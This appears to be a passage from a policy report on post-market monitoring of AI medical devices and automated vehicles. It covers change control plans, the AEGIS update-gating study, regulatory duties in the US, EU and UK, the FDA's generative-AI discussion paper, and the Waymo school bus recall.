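Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) explain in *AEGIS* that a change the maker planned and documented in advance does not require a new conformity assessment, the check a product must pass before sale. They add that it remains unclear which other changes count as a "substantial modification" and therefore require one. The article has little practical effect on medical devices so far, because the Act's main rules for them start in August 2028.

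Regulators have made fewer decisions about generative AI, which produces text or images. The FDA (2026) asked in August for public comments on how to assess and monitor medical devices that use it. In October, US and UK officials were still working on suitable rules, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

### The UK workshop of February 2026

On 11 February 2026, the MHRA brought together regulators, clinicians, companies and researchers to try out these plans on three products. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* reports the participants' views, which are not MHRA policy.

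| Product | What it does | Main difficulty with changes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepX AI's Dermosight | Helps clinicians assess possible skin cancers in a pharmacy-based service | The UK has too few images of darker skin for retraining |
| NHS Safe Summarisation | Uses a language model to summarise patient notes | The same notes can produce different summaries |
| Eye2Gene | Uses retinal scans and genetic data to help identify inherited eye diseases; still a research tool | Patients are few, and genetic results can take a long time |

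Delegates worked through a draft MHRA flowchart for deciding whether a change is significant enough to need a new assessment. The flowchart covers whether the change alters the product's purpose, what it does to the product or model, and what its effects might be. Delegates agreed that extending a tool from adults to children would probably be significant, and most thought the same about giving the public a tool made for professionals. They also concluded that the size of a technical change is a poor guide to its importance, because moving a decimal point on a screen could mislead a doctor more than a large change to the code.

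The delegates strongly agreed that regulators need to consider the cumulative effect of small changes. Suppose a maker may release any update that lowers sensitivity by no more than one percentage point from the previous version. Ten such updates could take the X-ray tool from 90% to 80%, the same fall as the faulty update, without any of them breaking the rule. The delegates wanted plans to track successive updates and state when their combined effect requires a new assessment. The simplest safeguard is to compare every version with the original as well as its predecessor.

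Delegates worried more about replacing an underlying language model than about adjusting its instructions. They thought a plan could probably cover small changes to the prompt, but usually not a switch to a different version of the model. The distinction seems reasonable, since a new model can change every summary at once. Applying it depends on the maker knowing that the model has changed, and delegates noted that such changes may not be clearly visible.

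Participants felt that a plan should exclude any change that the maker cannot adequately monitor. This rule would be hard to meet for Eye2Gene, because a hospital might wait a long time for enough patients with a particular gene variant. Nobody has yet defined how much monitoring is enough. The group also saw a problem with using one fixed set of test cases for a tool that keeps adding genes. The set gradually stops reflecting what the tool does, but replacing it removes the common standard for comparing versions.

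The discussion of rollback covered returning to an earlier version, switching to a different AI tool, and working without AI. The last may be impractical, because hospitals adapt their staffing and workflows to the software and often depend on electronic systems. For example, managers at one of the 60 hospitals might have cut the number of radiologists on night duty because the tool moved urgent images to the top of the list. Switching the tool off would not bring those radiologists back. A hospital whose last resort is working without AI therefore needs to keep enough staff to do so, and to practise it.

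Some delegates wanted regulators to oversee most changes, while others thought even some significant changes could have a lighter review. Delegates also noted that these plans are not generally meant for responding to device failures. A plan could set the conditions for rolling back one of its own updates, but a hospital facing an unexpected failure would still need an incident procedure.

### How corrections can cause loss of control

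Corrections that make sense individually can still make the whole system harder to control. If all 60 hospitals retrained their own copies, each copy might fit its local patients better. But the maker could no longer pool the results as those of a single product, so detecting a doubled miss rate would take about four months instead of two days. A trial at one hospital would also provide little evidence about the other 59 versions.

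Local thresholds do less damage if the software stores the score for every image. The maker can then calculate what each copy would have flagged at a common threshold and still compare the sites. If one model cannot serve everyone, a few versions are better than dozens. With five versions at 12 hospitals each, the wait would be 10 to 11 days.

Retraining can also reinforce the tool's mistakes. If lax checking lets half of the X-ray tool's misses through, the radiologists' reports will contain 600 wrong labels a year across the 60 hospitals. All of these labels would be on the kind of case the tool already misses, so retraining on the reports would teach it to keep missing such cases.

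Retraining poses a different problem for a tool that prevents illness. A sepsis model retrained on the records of successfully treated patients may learn to score such patients as low-risk. Labels from radiologists who have not seen the AI's output would help with the X-ray tool, but this kind of labeling cannot show what would have happened to a treated sepsis patient without the treatment.

An update can also help most hospitals and harm one. Suppose a new version of the X-ray tool raises sensitivity from 90% to 92% at 59 hospitals but lowers it to 75% at the 60th, which has unusual machines. Total misses fall from 1,200 a year to 994, so the combined chart shows an improvement, even though misses at the 60th hospital rise from 20 to 50. The maker should set a minimum sensitivity for each site as well as for the average, and leave that hospital on the old version until a newer one works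 better there.

### AEGIS, a proposal for automatic decisions about updates

Regulators require makers to control updates but seldom specify which measurements should allow or block one. Afdideh and colleagues proposed a way to automate that decision in March 2026. AEGIS, their system, repeats four steps whenever a new batch of data arrives:

1. Experts check and label the new cases. The system keeps a fixed "golden" test set that it never uses for training. It uses each new batch to test the model and then adds the batch to the training data.
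2. The maker retrains the model. AEGIS measures the new version on the golden set and the version already in use on the latest batch. It also calculates a drift score, the share of monitored inputs whose distribution has changed.
3. AEGIS decides whether to release the new version. In the sepsis test, it rejects a version with sensitivity below 65%. It asks for clinical review if performance is close to the minimum or more than 1.5 percentage points below the first approved version. It gives conditional approval, with extra monitoring, if 30–70% of the inputs have shifted or there are concerns about fairness or explainability. Otherwise it approves the version.
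4. Separately, AEGIS raises an alarm if the version in use performs too poorly on the latest batch or if more than 90% of the inputs have shifted.

AEGIS separates the release decision from the alarm, so it can identify the most dangerous situation, when the version in use is failing and its replacement is unsafe to install.

The researchers tested AEGIS on public records of 20,336 intensive care patients from one hospital and set aside 4,067 of them as the golden set. They retrained a simple sepsis model ten times and deliberately disturbed some of the later batches.

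| Round | New data | Sensitivity | Specificity | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Same hospital | 72–75% | 93% | Approve |
| 6 | Half from another hospital | 81% | 88% | Conditional approval |
| 7 | Same hospital | 70.2% | 95% | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 patients with extreme artificial values | 69.7% | 96% | Approve, with alarm |
| 9 | Same hospital | 82% | 86% | Approve |
| 10 | 25,000 records with corrupted labels and values | 43% | 99.9% | Reject, with alarm |

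Round 8 does not follow the stated rules. The new version's sensitivity was 2.6 points below the first approved version's 72.3%, so it should have gone to clinical review, as the round 7 version did after a smaller fall. The rules also leave a gap. If 80% of the inputs shift, that is too many for conditional approval but too few to trigger the drift alarm, so AEGIS could approve a new version without any warning about drift.

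The 1.5-point tolerance is also very tight. If sepsis is as common in the golden set as in the first training data, the set contains about 360 sepsis cases, and 1.5 points is only five or six patients. Afdideh and colleagues compared the figures directly and recommend tests that allow for chance when samples are smaller. Such tests seem necessary here too, because sensitivity is measured only on the sepsis cases, not on all 4,067 patients.

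AEGIS also does not identify the right remedy. The model's AUROC stayed between 0.91 and 0.92 in every round, including round 10, when sensitivity collapsed. The model still ranked patients about as well as before, but its threshold had become far too high. Blocking that version was right, but lowering the threshold might have restored most of the lost sensitivity without further retraining.

A second test used real differences between patients. The researchers trained a model to outline brain tumours on scans taken after treatment, then gradually added scans taken before surgery. They scored the overlap between the model's outline and an expert's from 0 to 1. On new batches of pre-surgery scans, the average score rose from 0.84 to 0.93. On the golden set of 200 post-treatment scans, it peaked at 0.74 and then fell to 0.70. AEGIS rejected the last five versions because they scored below the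 last approved version, even though all five were above the minimum of 0.676.

A fixed test set exposed this harm, which an overall average can hide. But the rule also withheld a model that may have been better for patients awaiting surgery. Keeping a separate version for each group could serve both, but it would split the evidence between versions. Some of the decline may also be due to chance, since scores varied widely between scans, and AEGIS rejected any fall below the last approved version, however small.

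The tests were simulations on stored data, and the researchers describe their thresholds as illustrative. They also did not measure how much staff time or computing AEGIS would need. The sepsis model used measurements from each patient's whole stay, including any taken after sepsis began, so it was not a realistic early warning tool. Using AEGIS at 60 hospitals would require golden cases from each, because a test set from one hospital cannot show that an update is safe at the others.

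In the sepsis test, AEGIS added every batch to the training data whether or not it approved the model. After it rejected the version in round 10, the 25,000 corrupted records therefore made up just over half of the training data for any later version. The design calls for logging the source and date of each batch, which would let a maker find and remove the corrupted records before training another version.

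## Dividing the work among makers, deployers and regulators

A maker can undo a faulty update within hours, but only after somebody has noticed the fault. Medical device law gives makers most of the work of detecting faults, although the patients are at the hospitals. Hospitals have fewer legal duties and often lack the staff to measure how well a tool works.

### What the law requires

| | Maker's monitoring duties | Deployer's duties | Who enforces them |
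|---|---|---|---|
| US | Handle complaints, report serious events and control design changes; study performance mainly if the FDA orders it | Report deaths and serious injuries; device law sets no general duty to measure accuracy | FDA |
| EU | Run a surveillance system with a written plan for every device; the AI Act adds a duty specific to AI | From August 2028, monitor high-risk AI as the maker instructs, and suspend it if it seems dangerous | National authorities |
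| Great Britain | Run a surveillance system with a written plan for every device | Test and list AI used with radiation imaging | MHRA for makers; in England, the CQC for hospitals |

The US relies most on the regulator to ask for evidence. Sandalow, Adams and Loud (2025), in *FDA Oversight*, explain that the FDA built its frameworks for static devices. Its main power to demand data on a product already in use is section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA can order the maker of a moderate- or high-risk device to carry out surveillance if at least one of these conditions holds:

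- A failure would be reasonably likely to have serious consequences for health.
- Significant use in children is likely.
- The device is meant to stay in the body for more than a year.
- The device supports or sustains life and is used outside hospitals and similar facilities.

The hypothetical X-ray tool for adults could qualify only under the first condition. A missed collapsed lung can kill, but the maker might argue that the tool's failure is unlikely to cause serious harm because a radiologist reads every image.

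The FDA can issue the order when it authorises the device or later. The maker then has 30 days to submit a plan and up to 15 months to begin surveillance. If the FDA issued an order on the day the faulty update reached all 60 hospitals, and the maker took the full 15 months, the tool would miss about 1,500 extra collapsed lungs before surveillance started. The FDA can act much faster once it has evidence of a fault, for instance by seeking a recall, but section 522 is a slow way to get that evidence.

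An order for prospective surveillance normally lasts no more than 36 months unless the maker agrees to a longer period or loses a formal dispute. A slow decline over five years could therefore go unnoticed. The order also binds only the maker, which still has to persuade hospitals to share their results.

Hardian Health quotes the FDA's description of surveillance as active, systematic and scientifically valid, a much higher standard than waiting for complaints. Few makers appear to have planned anything like this. Muralidharan and colleagues examined the FDA's public summaries for 692 AI devices in 2024 and found a prospective surveillance study in only 9%. Some makers may have plans that the summaries omit, but a hospital choosing a product would not know about them.

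European device law requires every maker, without waiting for an order, to gather data on its device throughout the device's life and use the data to update its assessment of risks and benefits. Makers of all but the lowest-risk class of devices must also write periodic safety reports. Notified bodies, the organisations that certify most devices before sale, audit the makers.

Article 72 of the AI Act goes further for high-risk AI by requiring the maker to actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance and check that the system still complies with the Act. Where relevant, the maker must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI. Device makers may fold this work into their existing surveillance plan, provided the plan protects people equally well.

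Article 26 requires deployers, such as hospitals, to monitor high-risk systems according to the maker's instructions, pass relevant information to the maker, and stop using a system if they have reason to think it is dangerous. But this lets the maker decide how much a hospital measures. If the instructions for the X-ray tool only require staff to watch for error messages, a hospital could comply without counting missed cases.

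The EU postponed Article 26 along with the main rules for high-risk AI, so it will not apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028. Article 72 kept its original start date of 2 August 2026 but, like the incident-reporting rule in Article 73, has little practical effect yet. For now, medical AI is regulated almost entirely through device law.

Great Britain's current surveillance regulations took effect on 16 June 2025 and resemble the EU's. They cover devices with either the British or the European conformity mark, while Northern Ireland follows EU device law. The MHRA can act against a maker whose surveillance is inadequate, and the CQC inspects hospitals under the radiation rules. When a scanner upgrade disrupts an AI tool's output, as happened with Mia's scores in Scotland, the evidence may be split between the maker and the hospital, which answer to different regulators.

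### How many hospitals monitor their AI

In 2024, 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI after deployment, according to a 2026 review. Paige Nong and colleagues found that 65% of the hospitals in the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey used predictive models, most of them supplied by the company that sold the hospital its record software. Among these hospitals, 61% had evaluated a model's accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had checked it for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins, those in larger health systems and those that built their own models were more likely to have made these checks.

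The two percentages are not directly comparable, because one concerns monitoring after deployment and the other concerns any evaluation on local data. Both also rely on hospitals' self-reports. A hospital could truthfully report that it monitors its AI if one person checked one tool's alert counts each quarter, but that check would probably not reveal a doubling in missed cases.

Small hospitals are at a disadvantage because much of the work takes the same time however many patients there are. Suppose that keeping the inventory up to date, matching flags to reports and discussing the results takes 100 hours a year for each tool. That is 18 seconds per image at a hospital that reads 20,000 X-rays a year, but three minutes at one that reads 2,000. Three minutes may be longer than the radiologist spends on the image. A hospital with ten such tools would need more than half of a full-time employee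 to monitor them.

### The FDA's contract with ECRI

On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026), the patient safety non-profit that also collects reports of AI errors, announced that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor how AI-enabled medical devices perform in real-world use. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had already discussed the contract at a Las Vegas conference on 18 November (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026).

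The contract comes from the FDA's device centre. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, describes the main parts:

- **Hospitals:** US hospitals will form a Clinical AI Advisory Group, and ECRI will recruit members until March 2027.
- **Data:** ECRI will analyse more than 12 months of data from devices in use.
- **Results:** ECRI will publish interactive dashboards and independent evaluation reports.

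If ECRI starts collecting data only after recruitment ends, a full year of results could not appear before spring 2028. Results could come sooner if hospitals contribute records they already hold.

Yesil, a physician who writes about medical AI, describes the project as a nationwide system that will monitor devices in real time. Schabacker described a more preliminary effort, saying ECRI was looking for hospitals to help build a framework for measuring devices over time where clinicians use them. His version seems more realistic for the first year, since hospitals have to agree on what counts as an error before anyone can compare their error rates.

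Schabacker did not disclose the contract's value, its timetable or the names of any hospitals. The value would help show how much monitoring the FDA expects. For comparison, Pennic reported that the FDA's contract with Cognita to test AI judges on radiology reports, a single method for a single kind of document, is worth $1.29 million.

Neither Schabacker's reported remarks nor Yesil's account makes clear how many hospitals will take part, which devices ECRI will study, or how it will determine whether an output was right. It is also unclear whether the dashboards will name products and versions, and whether makers will have to cooperate.

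The number of hospitals matters because the US market is large. If 20 hospitals joined and each used 15 AI devices, the group could cover at most 300 of the more than 1,600 products on the FDA's list, and probably far fewer because hospitals tend to buy the same popular ones. But a small group could monitor a popular product well. If four of the hospitals used the X-ray tool and each read 20,000 images a year, together they would see 69 collapsed lungs in about a month, enough to detect a doubled miss rate.

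Hospitals that volunteer probably already have data staff and an interest in AI, and their results may be better than average because they set up their tools carefully. ECRI could reduce this bias by paying small hospitals to take part and by supplying staff to do the matching.

ECRI has relevant experience, and says its patient safety organisation has gathered more than 8 million reports of safety events. But measuring accuracy also requires data on cases where nothing went wrong, which safety reports leave out. ECRI also can't order a maker to correct a product. Yesil describes the project as building infrastructure rather than enforcement, so the dashboards will protect patients only if hospitals, makers or the FDA act on them.

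The FDA has tried to build national surveillance of devices before. In 2016 it funded a coordinating centre, NESTcc, to develop the use of data from routine care. NESTcc later hired the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton for an active surveillance programme, covering medical devices in general, that was meant to detect safety signals and assess them quickly. AI adds the problem that a product can change while keeping the same name, so ECRI will need to record the version, threshold and connected equipment used for every result.

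### The FDA's ideas for monitoring generative AI

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper released on 18 August 2026, gives the clearest view of how the agency might divide the work for devices that produce text or take actions. The paper is not guidance and proposes no change in policy, and the FDA left open whether the ideas in it would need new legal powers.

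A generative device can receive almost any question and may answer the same one differently each time, so nobody can test it on every possible input. The FDA compares this with how doctors qualify, since they also aren't tested on every possible case. A device would first undergo benchmark tests of its knowledge, safety behaviour and other abilities. The maker would then confirm its performance in more realistic conditions, ranging from stored patient records to a silent trial or a prospective study. Riskier devices would need more evidence, with the FDA judging risk by how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do.

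Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the FDA paper's three main ideas for the period after a device is sold. The maker could repeat the original benchmarks at intervals. Independent clinicians could review a sample of real inputs and outputs. Someone could monitor the device for drift. The FDA asks whether other AI systems could do part of this supervision.

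Each method would catch different faults. Repeating the benchmarks should reveal whether a new version of the underlying model is worse at calculating doses, but not whether a hospital's patients have changed. Clinicians who review real cases could notice a change in patients, but they would find few rare errors. If one draft report in 500 contains a serious error, more than half of all samples of 300 reports will contain no such error. AI supervisors could check every report, but they may make the same mistakes as the device, as the five models that checked the brain-bleed detector sometimes did.

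The paper's most disputed idea is a trade the FDA is considering, in which it would accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for stronger monitoring afterward. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such devices authorised, has argued for this since 2024. It points out that a study before sale examines one version in one test population, months before launch, and that the cost of the study can bankrupt a company with no revenue. Continued monitoring after launch can catch failures nobody predicted.

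This is a good argument for more monitoring, but a weaker one for less testing. The first patients would face the extra uncertainty, and how quickly monitoring reduced it would depend on sales. Suppose the maker of the X-ray tool tested it on 50 confirmed collapsed lungs before sale instead of 500. The margin of error for a 90% sensitivity would grow from about 3 percentage points to about 8. If all 60 hospitals used the tool, they would see the missing 450 cases within two weeks. If only two hospitals bought it, that would take more than a year. A company that couldn't afford a study might also be unable to afford monitoring, and if it went out of business, hospitals could be left with a tool that nobody monitored.

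Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks the FDA may need new powers to carry out its ideas about monitoring, whereas its ideas about testing before sale seem to fit existing processes. Earlier FDA guidance allowed data gathered after sale to settle some questions about a device's effectiveness, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to leave those questions until after sale. Doing so would be safer if authorisation expired unless the maker delivered the promised data, because a maker would then lose sales by delaying.

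The FDA also asks who should do the monitoring. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm advisory, lists makers, clinicians, healthcare institutions, professional societies and standards bodies as candidates. The paper does not recommend one over another.

### Confidential files on foundation models

Many generative devices run on a foundation model from another company, which can change the model without the device maker's involvement. The law firm Katten notes that the FDA wants comments on what it should expect of a device maker that does not control the model it depends on.

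One answer is a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File. The model's developer would give the FDA confidential information, and device makers could refer to it in their applications with the developer's permission. According to Innolitics, the FDA is interested in the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, its results across patient groups, its safeguards, the availability of audit logs, and the developer's promises to announce updates.

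A file would not authorise the model for medical use. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Covington, explains that the device maker would still have to evaluate the finished product. This is sensible because the same model can behave differently with another company's instructions and data sources.

The promise to announce updates is probably the most useful part for detecting drift. If a model changes on a known date, every device maker that uses it can repeat its benchmarks that day. Without notice, a maker has to look for changes itself. Innolitics has suggested running a fixed performance test every night. This would reveal a sudden change in the answers within a day, but not a change that affects only cases missing from the test. A maker can also negotiate the right to keep using a specific version, as long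 as the developer still supports it.

The FDA recognises that foundation-model developers have little reason to take part. A large developer may earn only a small share of its revenue from medical devices and may not want to reveal where its training data came from. Device makers could press developers to take part by choosing models that have a file. The FDA could then see that ten products depend on the same model and warn all of their makers about a fault. But because the file is confidential, hospitals couldn't use it to complete their own inventories unless device makers told them which model each product uses.

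### What happens next

The FDA has received more than 500 comments on the discussion paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One came from ATA Action, a telemedicine group. *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the group wants makers to be accountable and to use predetermined change control plans, and wants federal and state authorities to run joint trial schemes known as sandboxes. Sandboxes could provide early evidence under close supervision, but they would not replace monitoring once thousands of clinicians use a product.

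Formal rules may take a while. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, with the main guidance following years later. The agency may move faster this time. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that over the coming year the agency intends to finalise its guidance on AI-enabled devices and to draft advice on generative AI.

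### Who should monitor, and who should pay

The FDA had asked a similar question about all AI devices in autumn 2025, when it requested comments on how to measure their performance in real use. It received more than 100 responses. MedTech Dive found that patients wanted stronger reporting after devices are sold, medical groups wanted makers to be responsible for it, and device companies wanted the FDA to rely on its existing rules.

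Hospitals have good reasons to want makers to lead. The AHA (2025), which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other healthcare organisations, asked the FDA to set standards for vendors and developers based on each device's risk. A maker knows how its product works, can compare every site that uses it and can correct all of them at once. It also earns money from each sale. If 60 hospitals each designed their own version of the same audit, they would duplicate much of the work.

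But the maker can't do the work alone. It knows how many images the tool flagged, but it learns which flags were right only if hospitals tell it. The AHA asked the FDA to deal with infrastructure barriers to measurement and to align incentives, which suggests that hospitals expect to do some of the work. A maker also has a commercial reason to blame a bad result on unusual patients or poor local settings, so an outside body should be able to check its calculations.

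Device companies mostly dispute the need for new rules. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that they recommend the FDA rely on quality management requirements, which already oblige companies to handle complaints and control changes. A second set of rules could duplicate this work and draw staff away from fixing faults. Lenz, however, identifies a gap in these requirements. A design change triggers new checks, but an AI device's performance can drift even when its design stays the same. A maker could follow its procedures and still not notice that a new scanner had impaired its tool's performance at a distant hospital.

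The case for hospital-led checks is strongest when a failure has a local cause. Only the hospital knows that it has opened a trauma unit or bought a portable X-ray machine, and its staff can stop using a tool the same day. At the Las Vegas conference, Schabacker urged hospitals to decide before buying a device how they will detect failures and who has the authority to take it offline. Health Data Management distinguishes three decisions: overriding a single result, suspending the tool across a unit, and judging that it is safe to use again. The third is easy to forget, but it may need a different decision-maker. A nurse may be able to stop a tool at night but should not have to decide whether the maker's repair worked.

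Schabacker also questioned how much a human check protects patients if the reviewer only glances briefly at an X-ray. He wanted hospitals to know what the reviewer should look for and to audit whether the review works. He compared the information he wanted from suppliers to a nutrition label, which would let a hospital see whether the maker had tested a device on patients like its own.

Large academic hospitals could do most of this themselves, and some build their own AI. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has proposed that Congress create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use, so that these models have rules but are not regulated as commercial products. Three experts supported the idea in RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. The framework would suit hospitals with statisticians and research committees,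 but it offers little to a hospital that has neither and buys all of its AI.

An independent national system could spread the cost and would have no product to defend. It could also identify a hospital where a tool had worked badly from the first day. In January 2025, AdvaMed, which represents device companies, opposed the related idea of using third-party laboratories to oversee generative AI. According to RAPS, it argued that such laboratories could duplicate the FDA's work and might not understand the context well enough to evaluate products accurately.

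The objection about context is fair for a laboratory that tests software on a standard set of cases, but much less so for a programme that uses results from working hospitals. Duplication would be a problem if ECRI and the makers each asked hospitals for the same data in different formats. The FDA could prevent this by requiring one format for both.

The remaining proposal is to concentrate extra surveillance on a minority of products. Paragon Health Institute (2025), a US think tank, agrees that testing before sale is not enough for AI whose unpredictability may take time to appear. But it would rely on general safety processes wherever extra surveillance would bring little benefit. Only devices that behave unpredictably and carry a medium or high risk of harm would need more. Some would be retested at intervals, using the original tests and the data from the maker's application, and others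 would need ongoing performance monitoring.

Targeting saves money and lets experts study the worst risks properly. A national programme that examined 50 products well might protect more patients than one that collected poor data on 1,600. But choosing the 50 is difficult. A locked X-ray tool would probably not be chosen for extra monitoring, because it looks predictable. Yet Mia's recall rate tripled during the Scottish study when the mammography software changed, even though Mia itself had not. Repeating the original tests would not have revealed the problem, because the model would have given the same answers on the same images.

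Waiting for signs of trouble has a similar weakness, because most AI devices in the FDA's database have no incident reports, including products that radiologists use every day. A targeted programme should therefore also check some products at random, much as England's health regulator inspected some hospitals whose data looked normal.

### The same choices at a small rural hospital

Suppose a rural hospital with no radiologist on site also buys the X-ray tool. It reads 2,000 X-rays a year, of which 20 show a collapsed lung. The tool normally flags about ten X-rays a month there and misses two collapsed lungs a year. The table shows how two faults would be handled under each arrangement.

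| Who monitors | Faulty update doubles misses everywhere | New scanner doubles misses at this hospital only |
|---|---|---|
| The maker | Found within days, if enough hospitals send confirmed results | Lost in the combined figures |
| The hospital itself | Found after about three and a half years | Found after about three and a half years |
| A national group of other hospitals | Found within about a month, if four large members use the tool | Not found, unless a member has the same scanner |
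| A programme that waits for incident reports | Found only if reports from elsewhere draw attention to the tool | This hospital would send about one report every 12 years |

The last figure assumes that staff report 2% of misses, as in the earlier example. The hospital would more easily detect a fault that produced false alarms. If a scanner upgrade raised the number of flags from ten to about 30 a month, staff or the maker could notice within a few weeks, without needing any confirmed cases.

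The faulty update is therefore the easier problem. The rural hospital doesn't have to detect it, as long as somebody pools results from other hospitals and keeps a record of which version the rural hospital runs. Either the maker or a national body could do nearly all of the work for this fault.

Central monitoring would also be much cheaper. Suppose a central team costs $300,000 a year and monitors the original 60 hospitals' 1.2 million images. If hospitals or the maker pay by the image, the cost is 25 cents each, or about $500 a year for the rural hospital. If that hospital did its own 100 hours of monitoring at $60 an hour, it would spend $6,000 and wait years for an answer. A flat fee would be $5,000 per hospital, so charging by the image matters a great deal to small sites. If the maker pays, it will probably add the cost to the price of the tool, but understaffed hospitals would not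 have to do the work.

The scanner fault is harder to detect because extra funding would not produce more cases. This hospital sees only 20 collapsed lungs a year, so neither the FDA nor ECRI could confirm a doubled miss rate there any sooner than its own staff could. Grouping ten rural hospitals with the same new scanner would provide 200 cases a year, enough to detect the fault in about four months. The maker or regulator has to form that group, since one hospital is unlikely to know which others have the same equipment.

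If no such group exists, the hospital has to rely on precautions that don't need statistics. Before using the tool on patients, it can ask the maker to test it on confirmed cases from the new scanner. It can send every missed collapsed lung to a radiologist at a larger hospital for review, which would take only a few hours a year. It should also have a radiologist read unflagged images promptly, so that a patient's treatment never depends on a tool whose accuracy at that hospital nobody can measure.

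## Vehicle fleets, hosted models and openly released models

In medical AI, the maker controls the software and the hospital sees the patients, but other kinds of AI divide control and information differently. A robotaxi company can own its cars, track their trips and update the whole fleet. A company that hosts a general-purpose model, such as one of those behind ChatGPT, runs it on servers it controls, so one update can change the answers every customer gets. When a developer releases a model openly, anyone can download its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the developer has no way of knowing who runs it.

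### Crash reports and monitoring on the road

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, does not approve driving software before companies use it, so it depends on finding defects afterward. Its main tool is the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs for three years. The order covers automated driving systems, which can do all of the driving in at least some conditions, and Level 2 systems, which steer and brake while a human supervises. Companies must report a crash if the system was on at any time during the crash or the 30 seconds before it.

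| What happened in the crash | Automated driving | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist, or an airbag opened | 5 days | 5 days |
| A truck towed a vehicle away | 5 days | No report for this alone |
| Property damage above $1,000, or less in some circumstances | By the 15th of the next month | No report |

The previous version of the order gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that the agency often took several days to follow up anyway, and that companies usually contacted it directly about notable crashes. The longer deadline therefore probably does little harm.

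A bigger weakness is that companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. NHTSA still receives this information, but a city or an outside researcher may not be able to tell whether crashes followed an update or happened outside those conditions. The data also contain basic errors. NHTSA acknowledges that companies have reported Level 2 systems as automated driving systems and vice versa.

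The duty to report begins only when a company learns of a crash. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other after a month, when federal investigators called. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, not to detect crashes. Consumer Reports wants any company technically able to monitor its vehicles to be required to find and report incidents. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, also lists makers' poor awareness of such crashes as a safety issue in its *Highway Investigation Report HIR-26-02* (2026).

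The order defines a crash as a physical impact. If a robotaxi drives past a stopped school bus and narrowly misses a child, its operator does not have to report it, although NHTSA can still investigate.

European rules are broader in this respect. An authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, and the maker's duties continue afterward. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires makers to monitor safety-relevant incidents on the road and report critical ones to that authority. EU Regulation 2022/1426, for fully automated vehicles, also requires reports on safety-relevant events, which need not be crashes. But reporting depends largely on what the maker recognises as relevant, and the authority that approved a car may be in a different country from the one where the problem occurred.

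In the US, NHTSA plans a rulemaking that would identify ways to predict and track the safety of automated vehicles, according to an entry on the Office of Management and Budget's website. For now, the order collects crash reports but not miles driven, so its data alone are not enough to calculate crash rates.

### The Waymo school bus recall

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, designed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 made this feature dangerous by changing how the cars predict what other road users will do. A car that had stopped for a school bus could now calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, when children may be crossing the road. Waymo described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

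Waymo had installed the release widely by mid-September. On 22 September, its monitoring detected a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it. This was the first known case, which suggests that the smaller rollout in the preceding weeks was too small or too short to expose the fault. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. On 30 October, a company committee decided to release a repair ahead of schedule, and Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

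Waymo took about two months to find and repair a fault across its whole fleet, whereas one of the 60 hospitals in the invented example would need about four months just to detect a doubled miss rate. Owning the cars also simplified the recall, because Waymo already knew which software each car ran and had no customers to notify.

According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a media report about an incident in Atlanta that also happened on 22 September. NHTSA thought there had probably been earlier incidents, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

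The Austin school district in Texas used cameras on its buses to document 19 violations by Waymo cars, and asked the company to stop operating while students were travelling to and from school. Five of the violations came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to reassure the district about its software updates, though some of these may have involved cars that had not yet received the repair. NHTSA asked Waymo whether it would suspend operations during school travel times and whether it planned a recall. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, more than three weeks after it had finished installing the repair.

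The violations continued, and Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, reports that the district had counted 24 by mid-January. That was 10 more than the 14 counted up to Waymo's letter ten weeks earlier, even though the period included the winter holidays. If the repair had removed the only cause, the count should have stopped rising on 17 November.

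In December, Waymo tested its software with the district's own buses. Such a test can reveal a common fault but not rule out a rare one. If a car approached a bus 50 times and stopped correctly every time, its true failure rate could still be as high as 6%. At that rate, a fleet that met 100 stopped school buses a week would pass about six of them.

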